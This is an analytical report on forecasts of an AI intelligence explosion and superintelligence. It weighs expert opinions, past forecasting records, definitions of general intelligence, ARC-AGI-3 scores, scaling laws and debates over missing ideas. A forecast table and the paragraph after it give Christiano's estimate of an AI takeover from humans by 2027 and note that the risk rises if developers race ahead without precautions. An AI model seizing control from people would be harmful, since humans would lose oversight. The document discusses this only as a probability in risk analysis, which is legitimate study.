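In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion published on 27 November (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed about a "software-only singularity". This is an explosion driven by better software alone, which might fit ten years of progress into six months. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 65% chance that "minimal AGI" will arrive before 2028 (Digg, 2026). Minimal AGI is a much less demanding milestone, a system that can do the cognitive tasks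 people can typically do.

| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 | "Likely", without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | End of 2027 | 35–65%, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | November 2027 | About 33%, if development does not slow |
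| Christiano | AI takes over from humans | November 2027 | About 10% |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | 2030 | Expects it, gives no figure |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | End of 2027 | 65% |
| Kokotajlo | Software-only singularity | November 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | Software-only singularity | November 2029 | 10–20% |

Only the last two rows are about an intelligence explosion itself. The superhuman AI researcher corresponds roughly to full automation of AI research, and Legg's event could happen without such automation.

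Takeover is also a separate event, and reading Christiano's 10% estimate for it as the chance of an intelligence explosion would badly misrepresent his view. His takeover estimate is lower than his estimate for superintelligence, which makes sense if people might keep control of a superintelligence or slow down before building one. He thinks the risk of takeover would be well above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions.

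Forecasts also depend on the conditions they assume. Suppose you give superintelligence a 33% chance if development continues at full speed and a 5% chance if companies or governments slow it down, and you think a slowdown is 30% likely. Your overall estimate should then be about 25%.

### The sceptics

Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify high confidence in a feedback loop that continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement. His median date for what Patel calls full automation is 2040. Still, a 10–20% chance of such an event within three years would alarm most people, and Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge.

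The economist Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings before he wrote *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), where he objects that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Building AI that outperforms experts in every field may also require data from those fields, which faster AI research doesn't automatically supply. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but says he has not studied it enough to defend it. If he is right, superintelligence could take much longer than the AI Futures Project expects, even if research on AI software accelerates as fast as it predicts.

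Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, takes a position in between. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the default rather than as one possibility.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, express a broader scepticism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that new methods may arrive quickly but take decades to spread through the economy, because firms have to reorganise their work and fields such as medicine have good reasons to be careful. They also doubt that AI could greatly exceed trained humans at tasks such as forecasting political events, where the unpredictability of the world may limit accuracy. They give no probability of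 an intelligence explosion.

Slow adoption is a good argument against sudden changes in the economy but a weaker one against an intelligence explosion inside AI companies, which set their own rules for using AI and can start using a new model the day they finish training it. Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it were built and deployed in the near future. So the two camps disagree mainly about whether strong AGI is near, and the history of electricity can't settle that question.

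Some people who warn of an intelligence explosion are unsure it will happen. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and others, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, warned in a white paper that a year's worth of AI advances could happen in weeks. According to Olson's *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (2026), they called such an explosion far from certain and named limited compute, diminishing returns and long training runs among the things that could prevent it.

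### The record of past forecasts

In recent years, most forecasters have expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Most LEAP forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

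The worst forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI's system solved one in September 2026. Todd himself had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Prominent people have often been wrong in the other direction. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a page from the AI Forecast Ledger, lists five settled predictions, of which only one came true. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code by then. But the site collects the predictions that got the most attention, which tend to be the bold ones, so its results are no guide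 to forecasters in general. Todd found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Events they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

A more technical forecast shows a similar delay. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours the following February, six months behind that pace.

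The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). It found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. But the scenario underestimated earnings. Its leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

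The group's forecasts have also moved a lot in a short time. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little, and the group felt somewhat more confident. The jump to 2027 came less than three months later. The August model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one the group inferred from METR's assessment.

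If a model gives an outcome a 4% chance and the outcome occurs, that is a reason to doubt the model. Suppose you thought the August model was 50% likely to be right, and your only alternative was a model that gave the same outcome a 40% chance. If the outcome occurred, your trust in the August model should fall to about 9%. Lifland and colleagues accept that the model went wrong but have not settled where. They now use it alongside several simpler extrapolations, which mostly point to 2027 or 2028. Because these extrapolations draw on overlapping data from the same few companies, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

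The record of past forecasts justifies expecting AI to master well-defined tasks sooner than the typical expert predicts. It is less useful for predicting acceleration after full automation, because no forecast about that has yet been tested. Most of the forecasters Todd examined correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, so forecasters have not been too cautious about everything.

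### What an opinion is evidence of

An expert's forecast can shift your credence by pointing you to evidence you can examine yourself, or by reflecting something the expert knows and you don't. In the first case, the forecast should have little further effect once you have weighed the evidence.

Much of November's agreement falls into the first category. Lifland and colleagues call METR's assessment the biggest single influence on their update. Patel also cites it, and Christiano cites both the assessment and hundreds of new mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic. Then the forecasts began to influence one another. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), Häggström writes that Christiano's words "carry considerable weight" and that the interview helped shorten his timelines. Mowshowitz asks why it took three METR researchers for people to believe what the companies had been saying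 for months.

Counting opinions that rest on the same assessment as separate evidence leads to large errors. Suppose each of four forecasters is twice as likely to announce short timelines if an explosion is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. If they reached their views independently, the four likelihood ratios of 2 would multiply to 16 and raise a credence from 20% to 80%. If all four adopted the conclusion of the same assessment, the combined ratio would be 2 and the credence would rise to 33%. Someone who had already taken the assessment into account should not change their credence.

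Private knowledge is a better reason to defer. One researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the companies had seen sceptical arguments repeatedly turn out to be false. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, which would widen the gap between what insiders and outsiders know. But insiders disagree with each other. Erdil works at Google DeepMind. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Hassabis and Erdil may both be right, since AGI could arrive without a software-only singularity, but working at a leading company doesn't lead everyone to expect an explosion.

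Company leaders also have money at stake. Suppose a chief executive has a 90% chance of announcing that AGI is near if it is, and an 80% chance if it isn't. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that AGI was near should raise that estimate only to 22% after hearing the announcement. Academics face pressure in the other direction. A student told Field and colleagues that anyone who talks about an intelligence explosion in academic circles risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Christiano's forecast is harder to explain by financial interest, because he wants AI companies, including OpenAI, to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. But he has spent much of his career on the dangers of advanced AI, and people who choose that work are more likely than most to find such dangers plausible.

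The results also depend on who is asked and who responds. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited. Most of the 25 ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the share among all 182 could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the other 157 agreed, to 97%, if all of them did. The invitations were not random either. The interviewers searched for papers on recursive self-improvement and used contacts from an AI safety training programme, although they also looked for people who disagreed. Sandkühler and colleagues checked their much larger survey for nonresponse bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates.

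Loyalty to a group can shape opinions even when no money is involved. In his *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Nielsen, a physicist, argued that neither side had very good arguments about whether ASI threatens humanity's survival. He blamed the difficulty of the problem, not the people working on it, but thought many of them were choosing their positions by "vibe, tribe, power, and self-interest". That criticism was about existential risk, not timing. He thought people would probably build ASI within three decades, perhaps much sooner, unless a disaster or a major effort to slow down intervened, and that this would almost certainly take ideas beyond the models of 2023. A person can therefore expect ASI within a generation without trusting existing methods to produce it or finding the case for doom convincing.

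A change of mind is often more informative than a forecast that repeats a long-held belief. Patel's is a good example because, as he recalls in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he had spent a year and a half arguing that AI models lacked basic learning abilities. But he gives his reasons in public, so readers can check them and need not rely on his authority. By contrast, if Erdil raised his forecast from 15% to 50% and no public event explained it, anyone who trusted his judgement could infer that he had seen private evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 6.

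## What a scientific account of general intelligence would have to provide

Forecasters extrapolate trends and consult experts partly because they have no theory to calculate from. Early rocket engineers did have one. In 1903, more than fifty years before anything reached orbit, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed a rocket can gain:

Δv = v × ln(m₀/m₁)

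Here v is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass at launch and m₁ is its mass when the fuel runs out. Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air. With exhaust at 3 kilometres per second, the rocket must weigh about 23 times as much full as empty. At 4.4 kilometres per second, the ratio drops below 9. Anyone who measured an engine's exhaust speed on a test stand could work out how far the design was from reaching orbit.

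A comparable account of general intelligence would list the necessary ingredients, such as an ability to keep learning after training, and provide a way to check whether a given AI has them. It would also give the rate at which ability grows with compute, data and research effort. Forecasters would still have to predict how fast those resources will grow, so the account wouldn't give a date for AGI, just as Tsiolkovsky's equation didn't give one for spaceflight. But they would no longer need to spread their credence about the necessary compute over ten orders of magnitude.

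### Two definitions of intelligence

Shane Legg had a formal definition of machine intelligence before he co-founded DeepMind. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected experts' informal definitions and condensed them into one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They expressed it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

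The agent, π, can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. An environment, μ, could be a maze or the game of chess, and it includes a goal because it determines the rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward is limited. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a typical random string of the same length needs a program about as long as itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum, so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents that follow Occam's razor by preferring the simplest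 explanation that fits the data.

The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment with a tiny weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher because it does slightly better than chance in almost every environment.

Nobody can compute Υ, however. Finding K(μ) means ruling out every program shorter than the shortest one known. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning estimates can approach the true value without anyone knowing how close they are. They tried to build a practical test from such estimates.

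Even a perfect estimate would not give a forecaster a date. Legg and Hutter did not know how high a human would score, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might come close, so nobody can say what score would count as AGI. They also deliberately left out computing resources. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. That is reasonable for a definition, but it means the formula includes no quantity, such as chips or money, whose growth a forecaster could track.

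The weights are also open to dispute. The ranking of two agents can change with the programming language used to measure K. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. An agent could score well and still be bad at the problems people care about if those problems are not mostly simple.

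In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests, argues that intelligence has no absolute scale because it is always relative to some range of tasks, and that human intelligence is more specialised than it seems. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms at finding the longest. They can pack shapes easily in two dimensions, with difficulty in three and hardly at all in four.

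Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills, over a given range of tasks and allowing for how unfamiliar those tasks are. Skill alone doesn't show intelligence, because with enough training data a developer can get a system to any level of skill at a given task.

A sceptical essay from November 2025, *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, uses the same idea to make a forecast. DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of 60,000 years of the video game StarCraft II against itself to reach the top league. By the essay's generous estimate, a human professional needs 23 years of practice, so people learn the game over 2,500 times faster. The essay argues that general intelligence requires fast learning, that current AI lacks it and that scaling can't supply it. It puts the chance of AGI before the end of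 2032 below one in 1,000. Someone with a theory of intelligence could forecast AGI this way, but each step has to be right, and new evidence on whether current AI lacks fast learning appeared in 2026.

### Learning unfamiliar games

In the first two ARC-AGI tests, a few examples show how one coloured grid turns into another, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The third, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to discover what their actions do and what counts as winning. They need only prior knowledge that people may be born with, such as that objects persist, that some things have goals, and a basic grasp of small numbers and simple shapes.

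*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures intelligence by action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs to solve a game on first contact. To beat the test, an AI must match human efficiency on average across a private set of games. At the launch, Chollet said that even the best models scored below 1% and that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize's *Results*, from the foundation that runs the tests, lists scores that rose very rapidly indeed:

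| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model turned each game into a compact set of rules, with its own algebraic shorthand for positions and plans. ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public. On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median for people who finished the level, and on average it needed about half as many. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people, even in games it could solve.

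The near-perfect scores came from a setup that carries the model's hidden reasoning over from one request to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which carries over only the notes the model writes. Some of the jump since July may therefore come from better memory management in the software around the model.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that current AI can't learn anything new quickly. They don't show that AI learns efficiently in Chollet's full sense, because the test counts moves within a game and doesn't count what the model learned in training. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use a test of this kind on systems with more prior knowledge than it assumes, and a model trained on much of the internet has far more. Adult players also bring decades of experience, so prior knowledge skews the comparison both ways, and nobody knows how to correct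 for it.

ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and AI research is especially open-ended.

### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed checklist. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over more than a century by studying which test scores correlate across people. Each of ten areas contributes up to 10 points, and AGI requires all 100.

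| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The tests of long-term memory storage include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day and the plot of a film from last weekend. Neither model could do this. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this deficit perhaps the biggest obstacle to AGI, because an AI that can't store new experience has to relearn the context of its work every time.

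*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, praises this definition for building on established tests and naming a precise comparison group. It also finds that the definition leaves open whether an ability counts if the AI shows it only when a person prompts it, an ambiguity that matters for automation.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that the total can mislead, because an average lets strength in one area hide a complete absence of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues concede this and recommend reporting the whole profile. Extrapolation shows why this matters. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a straight line through the two totals reaches 100 in early 2029. But both models scored zero for memory storage, so extrapolating that score the same way keeps it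 at zero. Neither extrapolation is a sensible forecast.

It is also unclear whether every item on the list is necessary. Developers compensate for missing memory by giving a model a huge working memory or letting it search through files. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. A year later, models were finishing tasks that take a person a working week. This doesn't refute the argument, because the models work faster than people and may not have needed that much context. But a workaround may be good enough for AI research even if a psychologist wouldn't accept it as a substitute for the missing memory. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Recursive AI", for a system that can develop markedly better AI without human input, and say that some strategically important kinds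 of AI could arrive before AGI.

### Pinker's objection and Aaronson's reply

Any attempt to borrow a theory of general intelligence from human testing faces a deeper objection. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, written when GPT-3 was still the best-known language model, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published a statement by the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and replied to it. They discussed g, the general factor of human intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and g is a statistical summary of that tendency.

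Pinker defends g as a measure of differences between people but calls it "a statistical construct with no theoretical foundation" and completely irrelevant to AI. He compares it to an overall pentathlon score. Good swimmers may tend to be good fencers, but that doesn't explain how bodies work, and imagining a superathlete with an enormous score doesn't help anyone build one. If superintelligence meant a very high IQ score, he adds, it arrived in the 1970s, when short programs could outdo anyone at recalling strings of digits. Pinker thinks superintelligence, like Superman's powers, is a bundle of abilities that people have imagined without understanding how one thing could have them all.

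Aaronson replies that a concept is coherent if we could recognise an example of it. His example is a machine that surpasses the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person. This doesn't establish that anyone can build one, but Aaronson sees no reason to think the human brain is near the physical limit, since the width of the birth canal and the supply of energy restricted its size, and evolution didn't shape it for algebraic number theory. He also imagines a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a single device for playing music, managing money and simulating physics. The sceptic could correctly object that each of these is very hard, but that wouldn't make the idea of the device incoherent.

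Pinker's criticism of g is sound. Chollet makes a similar one, noting that tests of physical fitness would also produce a general factor, yet a very fit person still can't survive on Venus. The criticism weakens the ten-area checklist as a theory, because abilities that go together in people need not go together in machines. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for long-term memory, a combination that would be very surprising in a healthy adult. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found many AI abilities rising together with training compute. This finding is useful for prediction but doesn't answer Pinker's criticism, since more compute can improve many separate skills at once, just as more training improves a pentathlete's.

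Aaronson has the better argument on whether superintelligence is possible. Something can exist before anyone has a theory that explains it, and one system can combine abilities that look unrelated. The models that master unfamiliar games also write software and prove theorems, whereas Pinker expected success to come from engineering aimed at each problem separately. But Aaronson says he can't give necessary and sufficient conditions for superintelligence and doesn't know when AI will achieve it, if ever.

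### From compute to ability

Researchers do have a formula for how AI improves with resources, although the quantity it predicts is a narrow one. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A neural scaling law predicts this loss from the size of the model and the amount of training data. The version that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 is

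L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. From their training runs, the researchers estimated E as 1.69, A as 406, B as 411, α as 0.34 and β as 0.28.

DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Increasing both tenfold takes about a hundred times as much compute and reduces the loss to 1.81. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, falls from 6.9 to 6.1, so the larger model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 6.1 equally likely tokens instead of 6.9. Nobody can tell from those numbers whether the larger model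 will be able to debug a program or design an experiment.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how well loss predicts performance on specific tasks. Models with the same loss tend to perform about equally well even if they differ in size, so loss does contain information about ability. In the best case, a simple curve connects the two:

y = a × e^(cx) + b

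Here y is the score on a task, x is the model's perplexity on text it did not train on, and a, b and c are constants estimated from smaller models. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the rest, scores were too noisy, showed no trend, fell as models improved, changed direction or jumped suddenly. Changing the text used to measure perplexity could reverse which training data looked better. Scores on one test of common sense improved smoothly in one study and erratically in another.

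Gradual improvement on each step of a long task can produce a sudden jump in how often a model completes the whole task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. Lourie and colleagues note that apparent jumps sometimes disappear when results are scored differently. Someone who knew the success rate per step could have predicted the jump in this example. But for AI research, nobody has a list of the steps or a success rate for each.

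The models in these studies were small by today's standards, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may make the predictions more reliable. But modern training also makes these predictions harder, because developers train a model further after it has learned to predict text, for example with reinforcement learning. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), this later stage often brings out latent abilities, so models trained with similar amounts of compute can differ widely in ability. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from this stage, which the formula for loss does not cover.

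Different kinds of ability can also produce the same task scores. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, in which a system uses a few compressed concepts internally to solve a broad range of problems. A system with a thousand separate tricks might match one with ten general concepts on a familiar test but fail on a new kind of problem. The paper regarded emergent intelligence as unproven in language models. The compact rules GPT-6 Astra wrote for unfamiliar games look more like general concepts than separate tricks, but a model's written notes are only indirect evidence of how it works internally.

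### The state of deep learning theory

A theory of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, could explain why scaling laws hold and when they will fail. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, April 2026) makes an optimistic case for such a theory but describes present understanding as "primitive". Engineers still find their training methods largely by trial and error and use little theory in their daily work.

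The obstacle is complexity, not hidden information. Researchers know the update rule exactly and can record every number in the network at every training step, which biologists cannot do with a brain. But billions of parameters interact with one another and with training data that nobody can describe simply. Simon and colleagues compare this to physics, where people made progress by solving idealised cases and measuring overall quantities such as temperature instead of following every particle.

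Simon and colleagues point to real successes. Mathematicians can fully describe how some simplified networks learn. Other results hold exactly for infinitely wide networks and are useful approximations for large ones. Engineers can also choose some training settings on a small model and carry them over to a large one, which saves a lot of money. They compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which were also found in data before anyone could explain them. Kepler published the last of his three laws in 1619, and Newton's explanation came in 1687. Until then, astronomers could use the laws to predict the positions of planets but had no good way of knowing what else the laws applied to.

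Simon and colleagues call the theory they expect "learning mechanics". They want it to start from first principles, make testable numerical predictions and describe how networks train, what they represent internally and how well they perform. A finished theory of this kind would cover much of the third item on the forecaster's list, because it could explain how a network's loss, and perhaps its skills, depend on its size and data. It still wouldn't establish which skills make up general intelligence, just as a complete theory of combustion wouldn't establish how much thrust a rocket needs to reach orbit.

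### The missing steps

To forecast full automation of AI research from first principles, someone would have to predict how much compute money will buy, what loss that compute will achieve, which specific abilities that loss will produce, and whether those abilities are enough to do research without human help. The first two steps are fairly well understood, at least for the initial stage of training. The third works for a minority of tasks, and researchers usually find out which ones by testing. The fourth has no accepted theory. Legg and Hutter's formula is too abstract to help, the ARC-AGI tests cover one important component of intelligence under artificial conditions, and Hendrycks and colleagues list what educated people can do but don't show that a machine researcher needs all of it.

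Understanding a possible intelligence explosion may require only a narrower account than a theory of general intelligence. It would be enough to know which abilities AI research requires, how to test for each and how quickly they improve. An AI might have all of these abilities and still lack others that people have, such as remembering a film. Whether a loop of AI improving AI would then sustain itself is a question for growth models. This narrower account doesn't exist yet either, but researchers can work towards it by watching AI systems do research and recording where they still need people.

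## Whether superintelligence could be built without such an account

Evolution produced human intelligence without a theory, so a theory isn't strictly necessary. But evolution took billions of years, and the short window closes in four years. For a forecast, it matters whether people can find what is still missing by trial and error in that time, perhaps with AI's help, or must first understand intelligence much better than they do now.

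### The case that ideas are missing

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people need to understand much more about intelligence first. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he argues that the first AGI will come from combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence, such as search and gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network in small steps to reduce its error. He believes, though without great confidence, that some necessary ideas are still missing. He thinks finding them takes rare, original thinkers, and that one insight often has to wait for another. By AGI he means something closer to what this report calls ASI, a system that could transform the world as humanity has, by developing its own ways of working things out.

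Benson-Tilsen, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a long written debate with Abram Demski, another former researcher at the institute, broke the reasoning into steps:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. Computers don't contain those ideas by default, any more than a pile of steel is a bridge.
3. There is no strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of them.
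4. So we know little about when AGI will arrive, although recent progress is some reason to expect it sooner.
5. Someone who knows little should spread their credence over a long period.

Benson-Tilsen uses the comparison with bridges to answer a common argument for early AGI, that it could arrive at any time because the old obstacles have gone. "Bridges don't hold weight just because there's nothing blocking them from holding weight," he writes. Somebody has to arrange the steel so that the load reaches the ground. He gives a similar answer to people who say that AI needs only one more ingredient, such as memory or self-play. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go through a simple kind of self-play, but children and evolving species learn from much richer kinds, which building the simple kind doesn't automatically provide.

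He also explains why impressive AI may lack the missing ideas. When a person talks fluently about an area of mathematics, we can infer that they would recognise its structures in a new setting and could modify them. We can't safely infer this about a language model, because companies train models hardest on tasks that are short, easy to score and well supplied with examples. Evolution, by contrast, selected for the results of whole lifetimes, so it could favour a mental habit that took twenty years to become useful. Mathematicians also publish finished proofs but seldom the hundreds of false starts behind them, so a model learns much more from text about the results of thinking than about the process.

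In his essay as first posted in 2023, Benson-Tilsen gave a 3–10% probability of AGI within about 10 to 15 years and 40–45% for the 45 years after that, with a median around 2075. He stressed that he had almost no idea how much more understanding was needed. In a later comment, he wrote that he still basically agreed with the whole essay. During the 2025 debate, he put the probability of AGI by 2030 at about 0.5–1%, which is consistent with his original 3–10% if most of that probability falls in the later years of the 10-to-15-year period.

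The fifth step is weaker than it looks, because someone who knows little about when AGI will arrive can assign probabilities in more than one way. If they know only that it will arrive within a century, they might treat every year as equally likely, which gives 4% by the end of 2030 and 30% by the end of 2056. They might instead spread their probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a wait of one to ten years is as likely as a wait of ten to a hundred. That gives 30% and 74% by the same dates. Their ignorance alone is no reason to prefer the first choice. Demski made the related objection that the same reasoning would prove bridges were a long way off even while engineers were trying to build them.

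### Retrying, and taking over the search

Demski began the debate with a much higher estimate, at various points 50% or 60%, for superintelligence by about 2030. He agreed with Benson-Tilsen that mid-2025 models did poorly at novel work and needed far more training data than people do, but he doubted that these limits were fundamental. One reason was the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a person encounters growing up. The entrants reached about the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2 was far worse than current models. Demski found this unsurprising given the entrants' small budgets and thought a well-funded attempt might do much better.

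At a live discussion before the written debate, an audience member named Mateusz compared AI research to whack-a-mole. Each time a critic names a flaw in language models, an optimist suggests a fix, and after enough rounds everyone should expect more flaws that nobody has named yet. Demski accepts this argument for AI safety, because the first flaw people miss in a superintelligence could kill them. But he rejects it for AI capabilities, where companies play "whack-a-mole with infinite retries" because they can change something after a model fails and train another one.

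The reply is a good reason to expect success eventually, but not by any particular date. If researchers need three months to fix each flaw, eight remaining flaws would take two years and eighty would take twenty. Mateusz added in the comments that a single hidden cause might be producing many of the flaws, in which case fixing them one at a time could take far too long to justify Demski's 60%.

Demski's other reply, which bears more directly on an intelligence explosion, is that AI can start to accelerate research before it overcomes all its limitations. Once it is good enough at programming and running experiments to "take the wheel", it can help remove the limitations that remain. He imagines this happening even with AI that has no originality. Such a system could search everything people have published about AI, combine the best ideas and turn them into working code. A professor may have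 a vision that would take generations of graduate students thirty years to build. If AI could build it in a few weeks, many ideas would get their first proper test.

Benson-Tilsen accepted that AI could speed up some research but thought it unlikely to more than double the pace of the research that leads to AGI. In his view, that research needs ideas that most researchers never have even once in their lives, and ten times as much free time wouldn't produce ten times as many. He thought the leading companies were mostly working on something else, so tripling their speed wouldn't help.

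Demski asked why progress towards superintelligence should depend on such rare insights when other technical work doesn't. In his experience, someone trying to speed up a typical algorithm can often make it 10 or even 100 times faster through several ordinary improvements. AI companies had also found new methods when they needed them. They added training from human feedback before ChatGPT's release in 2022 and introduced reasoning models two years later.

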